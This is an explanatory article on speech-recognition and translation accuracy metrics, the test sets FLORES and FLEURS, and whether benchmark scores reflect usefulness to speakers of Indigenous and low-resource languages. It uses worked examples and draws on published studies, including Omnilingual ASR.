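# Benchmark accuracy and usefulness to speakers in Indigenous and low-resource language technology

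## What accuracy scores measure in language technology

Language technology is software that works with human speech or writing, such as speech recognisers, machine translators, spelling checkers and voices that read text aloud. Speakers of English and a few dozen other large languages use it daily, but for most of the world's languages it works poorly or does not exist. Researchers who try to extend it to these languages usually report their success as an accuracy score, which measures how closely the software's output matches an answer that a person prepared in advance. Critics, many of whom work with Indigenous communities, object that a good score is weak evidence that a tool will help the language's speakers. Whether they are right depends partly on how the scores are produced.

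### How a benchmark works

A benchmark consists of test items, a reference answer for each item, and a rule for scoring a system's output against the references. For a speech recogniser, an item is a recording and its reference is a transcript that a person typed. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt reduces the method to one trick: split the data in two, let developers do anything they like with the training part, and rank their models on the test part.

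Hardt accepts most of the complaints about benchmarks but still credits them with driving the field's progress. Hardt argues that model rankings carry over from one test set to another. Image-recognition models keep nearly the same order on very different collections of pictures, while their absolute scores shift even between similar ones. A developer can use the ranking to choose between two designs, but an archivist deciding whether a speech recogniser is accurate enough to use needs its absolute score on the archive's own recordings, which a test set from elsewhere may not provide.

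A score also needs an argument connecting it to what people care about. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a chain of four parts: a phenomenon (say, mathematical reasoning), a task that stands in for it (school word problems), a metric (the share of exactly right answers) and a claim researchers draw from the result. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks reviewed, 53.4% came with evidence that the score supported the claim, and fewer than one in ten used a complete real-world task. The review excluded audio tests, so these percentages do not describe speech recognition, though benchmarks in that field have the same four parts.

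### Word error rate and character error rate

The usual score for automatic speech recognition (ASR) is the word error rate, or WER. A scoring program lines up the system's transcript with the reference in whatever way needs the fewest corrections, then counts the wrong words (substitutions, S), the missing words (deletions, D) and the extra words (insertions, I). With N as the number of words in the reference,

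WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose the reference transcript is "the old boat left the harbour before the morning tide" and a speech recogniser returns "the old boat left harbor before the morning tide came". The output omits one "the", replaces "harbour" with "harbor" and adds "came". Dividing these three errors by the ten words in the reference gives a word error rate (WER) of 30%. Lower is better, and the rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors but don't change the number of words in the reference. The character error rate (CER) applies the same formula to characters. Here the output needs ten character corrections against a reference of 53 characters, including spaces, so the CER is about 19%.

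One of those three errors, "harbor", is a correct spelling. *Lenient Evaluation of Japanese Speech Recognition* (2023) points out that word error rate (WER), despite its name, compares spellings rather than words, so "adviser" counts as an error when the reference has "advisor". English has few enough such pairs for developers to list them, but they occur constantly in a language whose spelling is unsettled. In *Advocating Character Error Rate for Multilingual ASR Evaluation*, K, James and colleagues (2024) give a five-word Māori sentence in which the word for computer may be written *rorohiko* or *roro hiko*, both of which native speakers accept. The two versions differ by a single space, so scoring one against the other gives a character error rate (CER) of 4.2%, but a WER of 40%, because the space produces one substitution and one insertion over five words.

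Bhogale, Javed and colleagues (2026) measured the scale of this problem in 22 Indian languages in *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages*. They compared the original human transcripts of a test set with a second set, which experienced transcribers had made by correcting a recogniser's output. On average, the two versions differed by 20.4 points of WER. Some of this difference comes from slips and unclear audio rather than spelling, and people who correct a machine's draft tend to leave its acceptable spellings alone. When the team listed the valid variants of each word and accepted any of them, WER for their best system fell by 6.3 points on average. In Tamil, the better of two leading systems stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 17.4 points to 4.3 because most of it had come from spelling.

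Long words also raise WER, because one wrong letter makes the whole word count as an error. Many languages express in one word what takes a sentence in English; *Language Complexity and Speech Recognition Accuracy* (2024) cites a Tatar word that takes seven words to translate. If a recogniser gets each letter wrong 5% of the time, independently, about 19% of four-letter words and 54% of fifteen-letter words will contain a mistake. Real errors cluster, so these figures are only a guide, but *ASR2K* (2022), a project on speech recognition for around 2,000 languages, found a correlation of 0.80 between average word length and the gap between its error measures.

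The same transcript can therefore score very badly on one measure and reasonably well on the other. *Automatic Speech Recognition of Low-Resource Languages Based on Chukchi* (2022) covers Chukchi, a language of the Russian Far East with long "sentence-words". Geng, Littell and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting SENĆOTEN Language Documentation Efforts with Automatic Speech Recognition*, built a recogniser for SENĆOŦEN, the language of the W̱SÁNEĆ people of Vancouver Island, which had 16 fluent speakers in 2022. Chen, Adeleke and Downey (2026), in *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages*, trained the same kind of model on English, Yoruba and Uneme, an endangered language of southern Nigeria for which they had recorded about eight hours of speech.

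| Language | WER | CER | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 51.1% | 16.7% | Chen and colleagues |
| Yoruba | 78.8% | 30.5% | Chen and colleagues |
| Uneme | 99.7% | 46.1% | Chen and colleagues |
| Chukchi | 75.8% | 18.7% | *Automatic Speech Recognition of Low-Resource Languages Based on Chukchi* |
| SENĆOŦEN | 19.3% | 5.1% | Geng and colleagues |

K and colleagues conclude that character error rate (CER) should be the main measure for multilingual work. In their experiment, 20 people per language rated four systems' transcripts of 50 sentences in English, Malayalam and Arabic. The raters' order of preference agreed better with CER than with word error rate (WER), by about four to five and a half points on a scale of 100. The raters had no particular use for the transcripts in mind, and the team warns that the result may not hold for a specific use.

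For some tasks, character error rate (CER) understates how much errors matter. Bhogale and colleagues note that on Indian-language keyboards, a single wrong character can force a typist to redo the entire word. Chen and colleagues tested a recogniser on Yoruba, where pitch distinguishes one word from another, and it got the tone wrong on more than a third of the syllables that carry one. They also score Uneme by individual features of each sound, such as whether the lips are rounded, and get an error rate of only 26.7%, which they take as proof that the model had learned something real about the language. That score is useful to a developer deciding what to fix, but a person may still prefer to type from scratch if the transcript has almost no correct words.

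When Geng and colleagues ignored missing or extra cedillas (small comma-like marks) in SENĆOŦEN, the word error rate dropped from 19.3% to 14.3%, so cedillas alone accounted for about a quarter of the word errors. Someone searching old recordings for a topic could probably tolerate those errors, but a teacher preparing a schoolbook would have to correct every one.

### BLEU and chrF

Translation has no single right answer, and scores for it rest on overlap instead. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, started from the premise that a machine translation is better the closer it comes to a professional human one, and took WER as their model. BLEU counts the runs of one, two, three and four words in the output that also occur in a reference translation, and divides by the number of such runs in the output. No run earns credit more often than it occurs in a reference. Without that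 cap, an output of "the" seven times over would score 7/7 against "The cat is on the mat"; with it, the result is 2/7. The four fractions, p₁ to p₄, then go into

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty (BP) prevents a system from scoring well by outputting only a few words that are likely to match the reference. It equals 1 when the output is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the reference length and c is the output length.

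A BLEU score means little by itself. In the original trials, on Chinese news translated into English, a translator who was a native speaker of English scored 0.26 against two reference translations and 0.35 against four. A second translator, a native speaker of neither language, scored 0.19 against two references, and three commercial systems scored between 0.05 and 0.09. The trials showed that BLEU ranked the two translators and three systems in the same order as human judges did. The researchers proposed it as a substitute for those judges when developers needed to check the effect of daily changes to a system.

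BLEU also depends on where words begin and end, which makes it awkward for Burmese or Khmer, whose scripts put no spaces between words, and severe on languages with many word forms. The score chrF, which Popović (2015), in *chrF*, introduced, compares runs of one to six characters instead, so a word with the right stem and the wrong ending still earns partial credit. It combines precision P, the share of the output's character runs that occur in the reference, with recall R, the share of the reference's runs that occur in the output:

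chrF = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

The usual setting, β = 2, gives recall more weight than precision. Popović (2017) added single words and word pairs to the count in *CHRF++* and found slightly closer agreement with human ratings, but tested this only on translation into English and Russian.

### How researchers made FLORES and FLEURS

Two test sets recur throughout work on smaller languages. *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (Goyal, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes the older one, built by a team at Facebook. The team took 3,001 English sentences from three Wikimedia sites, about a third each from Wikinews, the children's books of Wikijunior and the travel guide Wikivoyage. Roughly half the sentences concern travel. Professional translators translated all of them into 101 languages. A program then checked for text copied from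 online translation engines, and a separate agency graded the translations for errors. Any language that scored below 90 out of 100 went back for another round, and 45 languages needed retranslation. The team released 2,009 of the sentences and kept the other 992 on a server so that developers could not tune their systems to them.

The team started from English for practical reasons. The Wikipedias of many languages have few well-formed articles, and having the same sentences in every language lets a developer test any pair, Zulu with Xhosa as easily as English with French. But this means every text in the set outside English is a translation, with the stiffness translations tend to have, about subjects the team chose for general interest. Goyal and colleagues judged the stiffness a minor matter because systems for these languages still made far worse mistakes, but this argument weakens as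 the systems improve.

For *FLEURS*, Conneau, Ma and colleagues (2022) asked three native speakers per language to record themselves reading each of the 2,009 public FLORES sentences. Other workers checked the recordings, which left about 12 hours of speech in each of 102 languages. The first version lacked 21.5% of the sentences because no recording of them had passed the check. The team scored speech recognisers by character error rate (CER). Researchers still test on FLEURS. *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* (2026) uses it alongside recordings of the New Testament, and notes that religious recordings are among the only speech data available for many smaller languages. A FLEURS score measures how well a system transcribes people reading aloud, one at a time, translated sentences from news articles, children's non-fiction and a travel guide.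 It measures little of how well the system handles conversation, storytelling or the mixing of languages, which make up much of what a community may want to transcribe.

### Low-resource, endangered and Indigenous languages

Researchers call a language low-resource when it has too little digital text or recorded speech to train a model well. The label doesn't depend on the number of speakers, and Goyal and colleagues note that millions of people speak most of the languages in FLORES, including those the field considers low-resource. An endangered language is one at risk of losing its last speakers, and an Indigenous language belongs to a people native to a region, often one where a colonial language has displaced it. These categories only partly overlap. In *It's how you do things that matters*, Cooper, Heldreth and Hutchinson (2024) give the example of Latin, which has few living speakers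 but ample data for Google Translate. They prefer "under-served" to "low-resource" because they think the technology is lacking rather than the language.

*Not always about you* (Liu, Richardson and colleagues, 2022) uses three imagined languages to show the differences hidden by the single label "low-resource". Elephant has ten million first-language speakers and one accepted spelling system. Ocelot has 500,000 speakers and three ways of writing. Coyote has a handful of fluent speakers, most of them elders, and eight spelling systems introduced by successive linguists. Elephant's speakers want speech features on their phones, while the Ocelot and Coyote communities mostly want help with recording, preserving and teaching their languages. Collecting 60 hours of Elephant audio takes less than a year. Coyote's community takes five years to collect 16 hours because it does not want to exhaust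 its elders. The resulting speech recogniser has a word error rate below 20% for Elephant and just under 40% for Coyote. Few researchers would be impressed by the Coyote result, but it may still be good enough for the community if learners can correct the machine's drafts faster than they could transcribe from scratch.

The invented communities illustrate a real imbalance. Liu and colleagues found 163 languages that research abstracts in the field had described as low-resource. Ninety-nine of them were Elephants, including Danish and Bengali, and 25 were Coyotes. A method that does well across "low-resource languages" may have been tested very little on languages in Coyote's position.

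### The claim and three ways to read it

Drawing on interviews with 17 researchers in Australia, Cooper and colleagues urge their field to attend to how projects engage with communities and to stop relying on "de-contextualised model accuracy benchmarks as proxies for utility to communities". Such benchmarks score a model on test data without regard to who will use the system, for what, or with what consequences. Accuracy still matters, since a recogniser that gets every word wrong is useless, but the inference from a better score to a greater benefit can fail at different points.

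The problem may be the test data. If recordings of people reading travel-guide sentences are unlike anything speakers do with their language, a score on them predicts little, and the solution is a better test set, preferably one that the community has made or checked. Accuracy would still be the right thing to measure. This explanation is more plausible when changing the test data reverses the conclusion about a system, and less plausible when a carefully made local test still fails to predict whether people benefit.

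Accuracy may also be the wrong thing to measure, however good the data. Coyote's learners care about hours saved per hour of recording. Two systems with the same word error rate (WER) can save different amounts of time if one scatters its errors and the other confines them to a single mark that is easy to fix. If so, the remedy is to measure the time saved directly. Evidence for this would be a case where somebody recorded both the score and the benefit, and the two diverged.

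The most sweeping of the three positions is that no single number can measure usefulness. A teacher, an archivist and an elder may want different things from one tool, and part of what they want, such as a say over who hears the recordings, is not a property of the software's output. Hardt's essay lends this position a little support, because combining results on many tasks into one ranking is the same kind of problem as combining votes and has no perfect solution. Cooper and colleagues lean towards it when they ask reviewers of research papers on Indigenous languages to treat the process of engagement as a core criterion. It is also the hardest position to test, because a defender of scores can always answer that a new score, closer to what the community wants, would have detected the failure.

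## Six assumptions between an accuracy score and usefulness

*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) lists several assumptions needed to conclude that a better score means a greater benefit. The paper covers machine learning in general, but each assumption has a counterpart in work with small languages.

### Judging a learning method and judging a tool

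Whether something is good depends on what it is for. Hutchinson and colleagues give the example of a drinking glass, which shouldn't break if it is for a toddler and should make an impression if it is for serving wine to your boss. They apply this idea to models and distinguish two kinds of evaluation.

A learner-centred evaluation judges a learning method, so the "learner" is an algorithm, not a person studying a language. For example, a researcher can train two designs on the same ten hours of Wolof and compare their word error rates to see which learns more from scarce data, without considering users. An application-centred evaluation predicts what will happen when people use a particular model. It has to account for what Hutchinson and colleagues call the ecosystem, meaning the people, habits and other software around the model. They write the two goals as Understand(Learner) and Understand(Model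 + Ecosystem).

Learner-centred and application-centred comparisons are both legitimate. But if an archive or a school uses the result of a learner-centred comparison to answer its own application-centred question, it has to accept six approximations.

### From a community to an average

The first approximation replaces understanding with utility:

Understand(Model + Ecosystem) ≈ Utility(Model + Ecosystem)

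Hutchinson and colleagues call this assumption consequentialism, after the ethical view that only consequences make an action good or bad. It leaves out how the model was made. Suppose a developer trains one recogniser on recordings whose speakers agreed to their use, and another on tapes taken from an archive without asking the families. If the two produce identical transcripts, they are equal when judged by what the transcripts do for users. Hutchinson and colleagues object mainly to counting only direct consequences, which would exclude a consequence that a consequentialist could point to here, that the families may refuse to record again years later.

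The next step reduces the setting to the inputs X (recordings), the model's outputs Ŷ (transcripts) and the true answers Y (reference transcripts).

Utility(Model + Ecosystem) ≈ Utility(Ŷ, X, Y)

Assuming abstractability from context leaves out the people who work with the output. A recogniser that marks the words it is least certain of could save an elder time checking transcripts, even if they are no more accurate than another recogniser's. An evaluation that leaves people out can miss a lot. *NLG Evaluation* (2026), on software that writes text, describes an experiment in which language models answered health queries well when they received a written scenario or talked to a simulated patient, but much worse when they talked to real people, who often explained themselves confusingly.

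The same step also assumes that one true answer exists, even where two schools spell the same language differently. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) argues that accuracy measures in general penalise variation that a culture accepts. Sometimes the reference answer is also unfinished. *Investigating data partitioning strategies for crosslinguistic low-resource ASR evaluation* (Liu, Spence and Prud'hommeaux, 2022) includes a critically endangered North American language, which it calls Language H. All the recordings come from one elder, who helps to correct each transcript over several rounds. Some transcripts had been checked much more than others at the time of the experiments, so a recogniser could lose marks for a correct word if the draft transcript contained an error.

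With X, Ŷ and Y in hand, an evaluator usually drops X:

Utility(Ŷ, X, Y) ≈ Utility(Ŷ, Y)

Hutchinson and colleagues call it input myopia when an evaluator compares a model's transcript with the reference but ignores who was speaking. Lonergan, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Towards dialect-inclusive recognition in a low-resource language*, show what this can hide in Irish, which has three main dialects and no spoken standard. They trained a recogniser on a balanced mixture of the three, and its overall word error rate was 23.4%. The rate was 20.0% for speakers from Munster, 23.7% for Connacht and 26.3% for Ulster. When the team left the Ulster recordings out of the training data, the overall rate rose to 33.5%, which hid a gap between 22.8% for Munster speakers and 46.1% for Ulster speakers. The breakdown by dialect also led the team to decide to concentrate on collecting Ulster speech.

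The fourth step turns what is left into an average:

Utility(Ŷ, Y) ≈ E{Utility(ŷ, y)}

The small letters stand for a single output and its true answer, and E stands for the average over all such pairs. This is the quantifiability assumption, that a single number can express the effect on each person and that different people's numbers can be averaged. Hutchinson and colleagues cite a paper on algorithmic fairness that measures "the cost of detention in units of crime prevented". In a language community, a transcript might give forty pupils something to read but also expose one family's account of a death. The average effect may well be positive, but the pupils' gain does nothing for the family. Some global comparisons of language technology go further and set utility equal to normalised performance.

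Averaging also introduces weights that nobody chose. Word error rate pools all the words in a test set, so a speaker who contributed ten hours counts about ten times as much as one who contributed one hour.

### When some errors cost more than others

The fifth assumption, equivalent failures, gives every right answer a value of 1 and every wrong answer a value of 0. The average of ones and zeros is the share of ones, so average utility becomes the probability of being right:

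E{Utility(ŷ, y)} ≈ P(ŷ = y)

Word error rate is not strictly a probability, because it can exceed 100%, but it also rests on the assumption that every wrong word does equal harm. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) note that a 9% error rate on a message of eleven sentences could mean one wrong word in every eleven, or ten perfect sentences and one missing entirely.

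A hypothetical example shows how the assumption can reverse a choice between tools. Every 100 words in an archive include 10 names of people and places and 20 grammatical particles, small words that mark things like tense or a question. Recogniser A gets only the names wrong, while Recogniser B gets only the particles wrong.

| Per 100 words | Recogniser A | Recogniser B |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 10% | 20% |
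| Names correct | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Particles correct | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

A has half the error rate of B, with 10 wrong names per 100 words against B's 20 wrong particles. But a woman who searches the archive for her grandfather's name will find no mention of him in A's transcripts and every mention in B's. If we weight each wrong name by n and each wrong particle by p, according to how much they harm the user, A's errors total 10n per 100 words and B's total 20p, so B is the better tool whenever n is more than twice p. Word error rate sets n equal to p. B is much better for a search by name, where p is close to zero, while A is better for a linguist who studies the particles, for whom n is close to zero. Someone correcting the whole transcript by hand would also choose A, unless a name takes more than twice as long to fix as a particle.

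Real recognisers get names wrong more often than other words, though their errors don't divide so neatly. *AfriNames* (Olatunji, Afonja and colleagues, 2023) tested recognisers on English spoken with African accents. One commercial service transcribed the Igbo name Ifeadigo as "if you did good" and Chiamaka as "she america". OpenAI's Whisper, the best of the existing systems, had a word error rate of 18.7% on sentences without names and 41.2% on sentences with African names.

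The team then trained a smaller version of Whisper on speech full of such names. Its word error rate on the sentences with African names fell from 48.8% to 10.8%, but its character error rate on the names alone fell only from 91.3% to 70.4%. The second measure is rough, since a program had to locate the names in each transcript before scoring them. Still, the team had produced many of its sentences by inserting names into 140 templates, so the model may have learned the templates much better than the names.

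*Swiss Parliaments Corpus Re-Imagined (SPC_R)* (2025) reports, from experience rather than a count, that most of the Whisper errors that make Swiss German transcripts hard to follow are now in names. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) reports a result close to the case of A and B. It compares two ways of finding names in speech: transcribing first and then labelling the names in the text, or doing both with a single model. Transcribing first typically produced more accurate transcripts, even where it was worse at finding names. The work hypothesizes that this may be because the single model gets more names right but more of the other words wrong.

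*A Paradigm for Interpreting Metrics and Identifying Critical Errors* (2026) found that correcting nouns and names improved French transcripts most, followed by verbs, and that correcting conjunctions and pronouns made little difference. Error weights based on these results may not suit a language whose particles show who did what to whom, or how the speaker came to know it.

The best evidence on the other side comes from searches of American news broadcasts. Garofolo, Auzanne and Voorhees, in *The TREC Spoken Document Retrieval Track*, describe a 1997 trial in which search systems had to find one story for each of 47 queries. The recognisers they measured got 35% to 40% of the words in an average story wrong. Even so, the best search system ranked the right story first for 76.6% of the queries, against 78.7% when it searched transcripts typed by people, a difference of one query. Allan,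 a specialist in information retrieval, suggests that searches still work despite errors because important words recur and related words surround them. If a recogniser misses a name 40% of the time, and each miss is independent, it will miss all three mentions of that name in a story only about 6% of the time. In later trials of this kind, researchers found that word error rate correlated highly with search quality, and that errors in names alone correlated slightly more strongly.

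Repetition does not help when a recogniser gets the same name wrong every time, as A does. In the 1997 trial, the best system's success rate dropped to 63.8% with a weaker recogniser. Garofolo and colleagues attributed the general decline with that recogniser to its high error rate and the many words outside its vocabulary. Family and place names from a small community are likely to be missing from a recogniser's vocabulary. An accuracy score is therefore a fair guide to how well topic searches work in a well-covered language, but a much poorer guide to how well searches for a person work in a language with little training data.

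### From a community's recordings to a test set

One approximation remains. The evaluator can't score the model on everything it will ever transcribe, and uses a sample:

P(ŷ = y) ≈ P(ŷ′ = y′)

The primes mark the test data. The assumption here is test data validity, which fails if the test data differ from what people will use the model on, for example if the test sentences come from a travel guide and people use the model on an elder's stories.

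When there are few speakers, the choice of test sample can decide the result. Liu and colleagues, the team that worked on Language H, repeatedly trained recognisers with one speaker's recordings held back for testing. In Fongbe, a language of Benin, the error rates for the easiest and hardest speakers were almost 55 points apart. Language H has only one speaker, so the team held back one recording session at a time, and the rates still varied by more than 25 points. When they divided the recordings at random, the results were much steadier and close to the average over the held-back speakers or sessions. They recommend random division for estimating how well a method works in general. But an archivist with one box of untranscribed tapes can't tell from that average whether those tapes will be easy or hard to recognise.

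Tools with similar error rates in one recording condition can differ widely in another. Mansoor and colleagues, who work for a dictation company, tested two commercial services on English. Their error rates were 7.4% and 7.3% on speech read aloud in a quiet room, but 34.7% and 8.8% on whispered messages. The size of that gap is very uncertain (plausibly 10 to 52 points) because the test used one speaker and 16 whispered messages. Still, the quiet-room results alone would have given a buyer no reason to prefer either service.

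### How researchers evaluate in practice

Hutchinson and colleagues read 200 papers from leading conferences to see how common these assumptions are. Half were language papers from 2017 to 2021, and half were image papers from 2019 to 2021. Of the 200 papers, 195 evaluated a model.

| | All 195 papers | 97 language papers |
|---|---|---|
| Used test data drawn in the same way as the training data | 175 | 78 |
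| Also or only used test data drawn differently | 53 | 28 |
| Reported whether differences were statistically significant | 31 | 24 |
| Reported error bars | 26 | 10 |

A significance test measures how easily chance could have produced a difference between two systems, and an error bar shows how far a score might move with another sample or training run. Both matter most when test sets are small, as they nearly always are for endangered languages. The researchers also found that papers rarely broke results down by group or gave examples of a model's errors.

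This small survey covers published research, not the decisions of people who release or adopt tools. Most of the papers set out to compare learning methods, and similar training and test data are a reasonable choice for that purpose. A school looking for application-centred evidence would have found little in these papers, but the survey can't show how many schools or developers treated the scores as such evidence.

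Newer counts cover related questions. Bean and colleagues reviewed language-model benchmarks published from 2018 to 2024 and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. They also found that 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact match, the plainest form of the assumption that failures are equivalent. The 16.0% is almost the same as the share of papers with significance tests in the older survey, but that survey covered papers that introduce models, not benchmarks, so the two figures don't show a trend. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed the forms that authors filled in for EMNLP 2025, a large language-technology conference. It found that 53% of authors in the main track set aside the question about potential risks. The forms are a rough guide to practice, since 15.5% of them contained contradictory answers.

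Very few papers directly measure whether a system benefits its users. Reiter (2025), in *Examples of evaluating real-world impact*, estimates that perhaps one in a thousand papers in the field's main archive measures what a system did for its real users, and that two-thirds of those mention the result only briefly, usually after several pages on test-set scores. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) gathers 257 papers, dating back to 1981, that criticise how the field evaluates its systems. *NLG Evaluation* expresses the hope that studies of real-world impact will be much more common by 2036, but expects most evaluations to keep using simpler and cheaper methods.

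### Which simplifications are worth making

Every evaluation has to simplify somewhere, and the work a detailed one takes is a serious argument for accuracy scores. A team that reports separate error rates for names and other words, in both stories and conversation, for each of three dialects needs twelve figures and enough transcribed speech to make each one reliable. In a community with a few fluent elders, providing that speech takes time they could spend teaching.

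Hutchinson and colleagues largely accept this. They write that evaluators may not always be able to avoid all six assumptions, and ask them to acknowledge and examine the ones they keep. They also point out that more sophisticated evaluations usually give up only one or two. For example, testing how a model copes with unfamiliar data addresses only the assumption of test data validity. They suggest that even a handful of comments from people the model affects can usefully accompany a score.

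Their argument has a gap of its own, because the approximation signs in their "pseudo-formal" notation show where a score can diverge from usefulness, but not how far or how often. If the losses are small, or affect every candidate equally, the most accurate tool is still the best choice, as it often was in the news searches. Whether the losses are small in a given community is an empirical question, and some of the checks take little work. Lonergan and colleagues needed only to know each speaker's dialect. An archive could count how many names came out right in a few pages of transcript.

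The six steps also need different repairs. A better score could address the assumption that the test data are valid and, in a name search, the assumption that failures are equivalent. Consent is harder to build into a score. If an evaluator added a point for it, a recogniser trained on tapes taken without permission could make up the point by getting a few more words right. Families who object to the taking of the tapes are asking for a requirement that no gain in accuracy can offset.

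## Global utility scores and speech recognition for 1,600 languages

Accepting the six assumptions makes it possible to compare technology across thousands of languages at once, which no programme of interviews could do. The best case for accuracy scores therefore comes from global work, such as a formula for how well technology serves the world's speakers and a speech recogniser that covers more than 1,600 languages.

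### Weighting accuracy by demand

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, set out to estimate how much of the global demand for language technology existing systems meet. They start with the utility of a technology in a language l:

u_l = performance_l / best possible performance

Performance is an ordinary accuracy score. Where a perfect score is undefined or out of reach, they divide by the best result that anyone has reported. For translation this is a BLEU score of 70, between Serbian and Croatian, so a system that scores 35 has a utility of 0.5. Each language then receives a share of the total demand:

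d_l = n_l^τ / Σ n^τ

Here n_l is the number of speakers, and the sum runs over all languages. The exponent τ (tau) controls how much population matters. At τ = 1, demand is proportional to the number of speakers, so every person counts equally. At τ = 0, every language counts equally, because any number to the power of zero is 1. The global score adds up the utilities, weighted by demand:

M_τ = Σ d_l × u_l

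It runs from 0, when nobody benefits, to 1, when every language has perfect technology.

Suppose the world has two languages, one with 1,000,000 speakers and a utility of 0.9, the other with 1,000 speakers and a utility of 0.2. A developer then raises the smaller language's utility to 0.9.

| τ | Small language's share of demand | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.8993 | 0.9000 | 0.0007 |
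| 0.4 | 5.9% | 0.8585 | 0.9000 | 0.0415 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.5500 | 0.9000 | 0.3500 |

At τ = 1, the developer could have earned the same credit by moving the large language from 0.9 to 0.9007, a change that no user would notice. At τ = 0, the work on the small language counts 500 times as much as that change. The formula does not set τ, and choosing it is an ethical decision. When Blasi and colleagues ranked the languages most worth improving, a high τ favoured Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, an intermediate τ favoured languages such as Amharic, Bambara and Yoruba, and a low τ favoured small languages such as Warlpiri and North Sami.

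Their survey found that the established question-answering tests together covered only 17 languages. They also found that the approximate GDP of a language's speakers predicted the number of research papers about it better than the number of speakers did. Papers that covered more languages did not receive more citations.

Blasi and colleagues write that their utility measure would ideally capture how well a system solves the problems people bring to it. They warn that the relation between performance and "true" utility may be complex and non-linear, and note in an appendix that even a statistically significant gain in a score may be imperceptible to users. For example, raising a speech recogniser's utility from 0.2 to 0.5 may achieve nothing if its drafts still take longer to correct than to type from scratch. A further rise to 0.6 might then bring most of the benefit, even though it adds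 only a third as much under the formula.

The demand term is an equally rough proxy. It gives a language the same share for every technology, although a community whose members all speak English may have little use for translation into English but much use for searchable recordings. The term does not depend on what speakers say they want, whatever the value of τ.

### What happens when researchers compete on the global score

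*GlobalBench* (Song, Cui and colleagues, 2023) turned the formula into a public leaderboard that ranks each submission by how much it raises the global score, so a modest system for a neglected language can rank above a slightly better one for English. At launch, the leaderboard had 966 datasets in 190 languages and system results in 62. For software that finds the names of people and places in text, the score was 0.4489 when weighted by speakers but 0.0067 when every language counted equally. An average over the supported languages would not have shown this difference.

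The leaderboard gives a utility of zero to any language without a test set. When someone contributes a test set for a language that a model already handles, the measured utility jumps and the contributor gets the credit. Song and colleagues intended this as a reward for collecting data, but the test set does not change the tool available to speakers. Translation scored 0.0485, about a ninth of the score for finding names, largely because the submitted translation systems covered far fewer of the world's speakers. Portuguese appeared among the most under-served languages, along with Punjabi and Wu Chinese, because the usual multilingual test sets did not include it.

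In *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology*, Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar (2022) applied the formula to India at τ = 1 and added two measures. The first is the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality, which here is 0 when a technology works equally well in every language and approaches 1 when it works in only one. The second is an efficiency score that rewards a model for speed and for using less than 16 GB of memory, since an accurate model is no use to people whose devices cannot run it. These measures correct omissions in the formula, but the study covers only English and India's 22 officially recognised languages, the smallest of which is Bodo, with 1.6 million speakers. India has 121 languages with more than 10,000 speakers, so the study leaves out about a hundred of them.

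### How Omnilingual ASR works

*Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of speech recognisers that Meta released in November 2025. The recognisers support more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that previously had none.

Each recogniser has an encoder, which turns sound into a string of numbers that represent its features, and a decoder, which turns those numbers into letters. The encoder learned to do this from 4.3 million hours of speech without transcripts. The training program hid short stretches of a recording, and the encoder had to pick out the missing sound from among 100 decoys. In the most accurate versions, the decoder is the kind of network that powers chatbots and writes the transcript one character at a time. The encoders range from 300 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to about 7 billion, and the smallest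 models can run on low-power devices.

Speakers can also add a language without retraining anything. The team trained a separate model on groups of recordings, each group in a single language. Every recording but the last came with its transcript, and the model had to transcribe the last one. It learned to pick up a language's spelling from the examples. On 32 languages left out of this training, its character error rate with ten examples averaged 14.4%, against 26.3% for the better of two models that received none. In a German trial, a model without examples wrote "vas komt als nekstes" for *was kommt als nächstes* ("what comes next"), while the model with examples missed only one letter.

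Half of those 32 languages had plenty of data and appeared in several test sets, so the average may not hold for a community with only a few old tapes. The method also requires an established writing system, and Keren and colleagues included only languages that had one.

For languages with little recorded speech online, Meta worked with local organisations that recruited and paid native speakers. It planned to record ten speakers for an hour each in 350 to 400 languages. Speakers chose from more than 1,500 prompts and could move away from the topic. Meta published the recordings and also funded data collection by African universities and by volunteers on Mozilla's Common Voice, a public collection of recorded speech.

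This is much more contact with speakers than a typical benchmark involves. Keren and colleagues also cite the paper by Cooper, Heldreth and Hutchinson in support of collaboration with communities. They acknowledge that payment does not solve every problem, since some people may feel financial pressure to contribute, and that others could use the technology for surveillance. A character error rate does not measure either risk, and it may not even show that a recording is in the wrong language. Speakers found by a different contractor checked samples from 206 languages for the team and discovered wrong labels in 20 of the languages.

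### Which languages met the threshold, and on what kind of speech

The largest model achieved a character error rate of 10% or less in 1,237 of 1,570 languages. A second count covers a slightly different set of languages, grouped by how much transcribed speech the model had for training.

| Transcribed training speech | Languages | Character error rate below 10% | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 hours | 249 | 236 | 95% |
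| 10 to 50 hours | 881 | 841 | 95% |
| Less than 10 hours | 546 | 195 | 36% |

Keren and colleagues call the threshold very coarse. If one character in ten is wrong and the errors are independent, about 41% of five-letter words contain a mistake. The character error rate also doesn't show which characters are wrong, a limitation Chen and colleagues found with tone.

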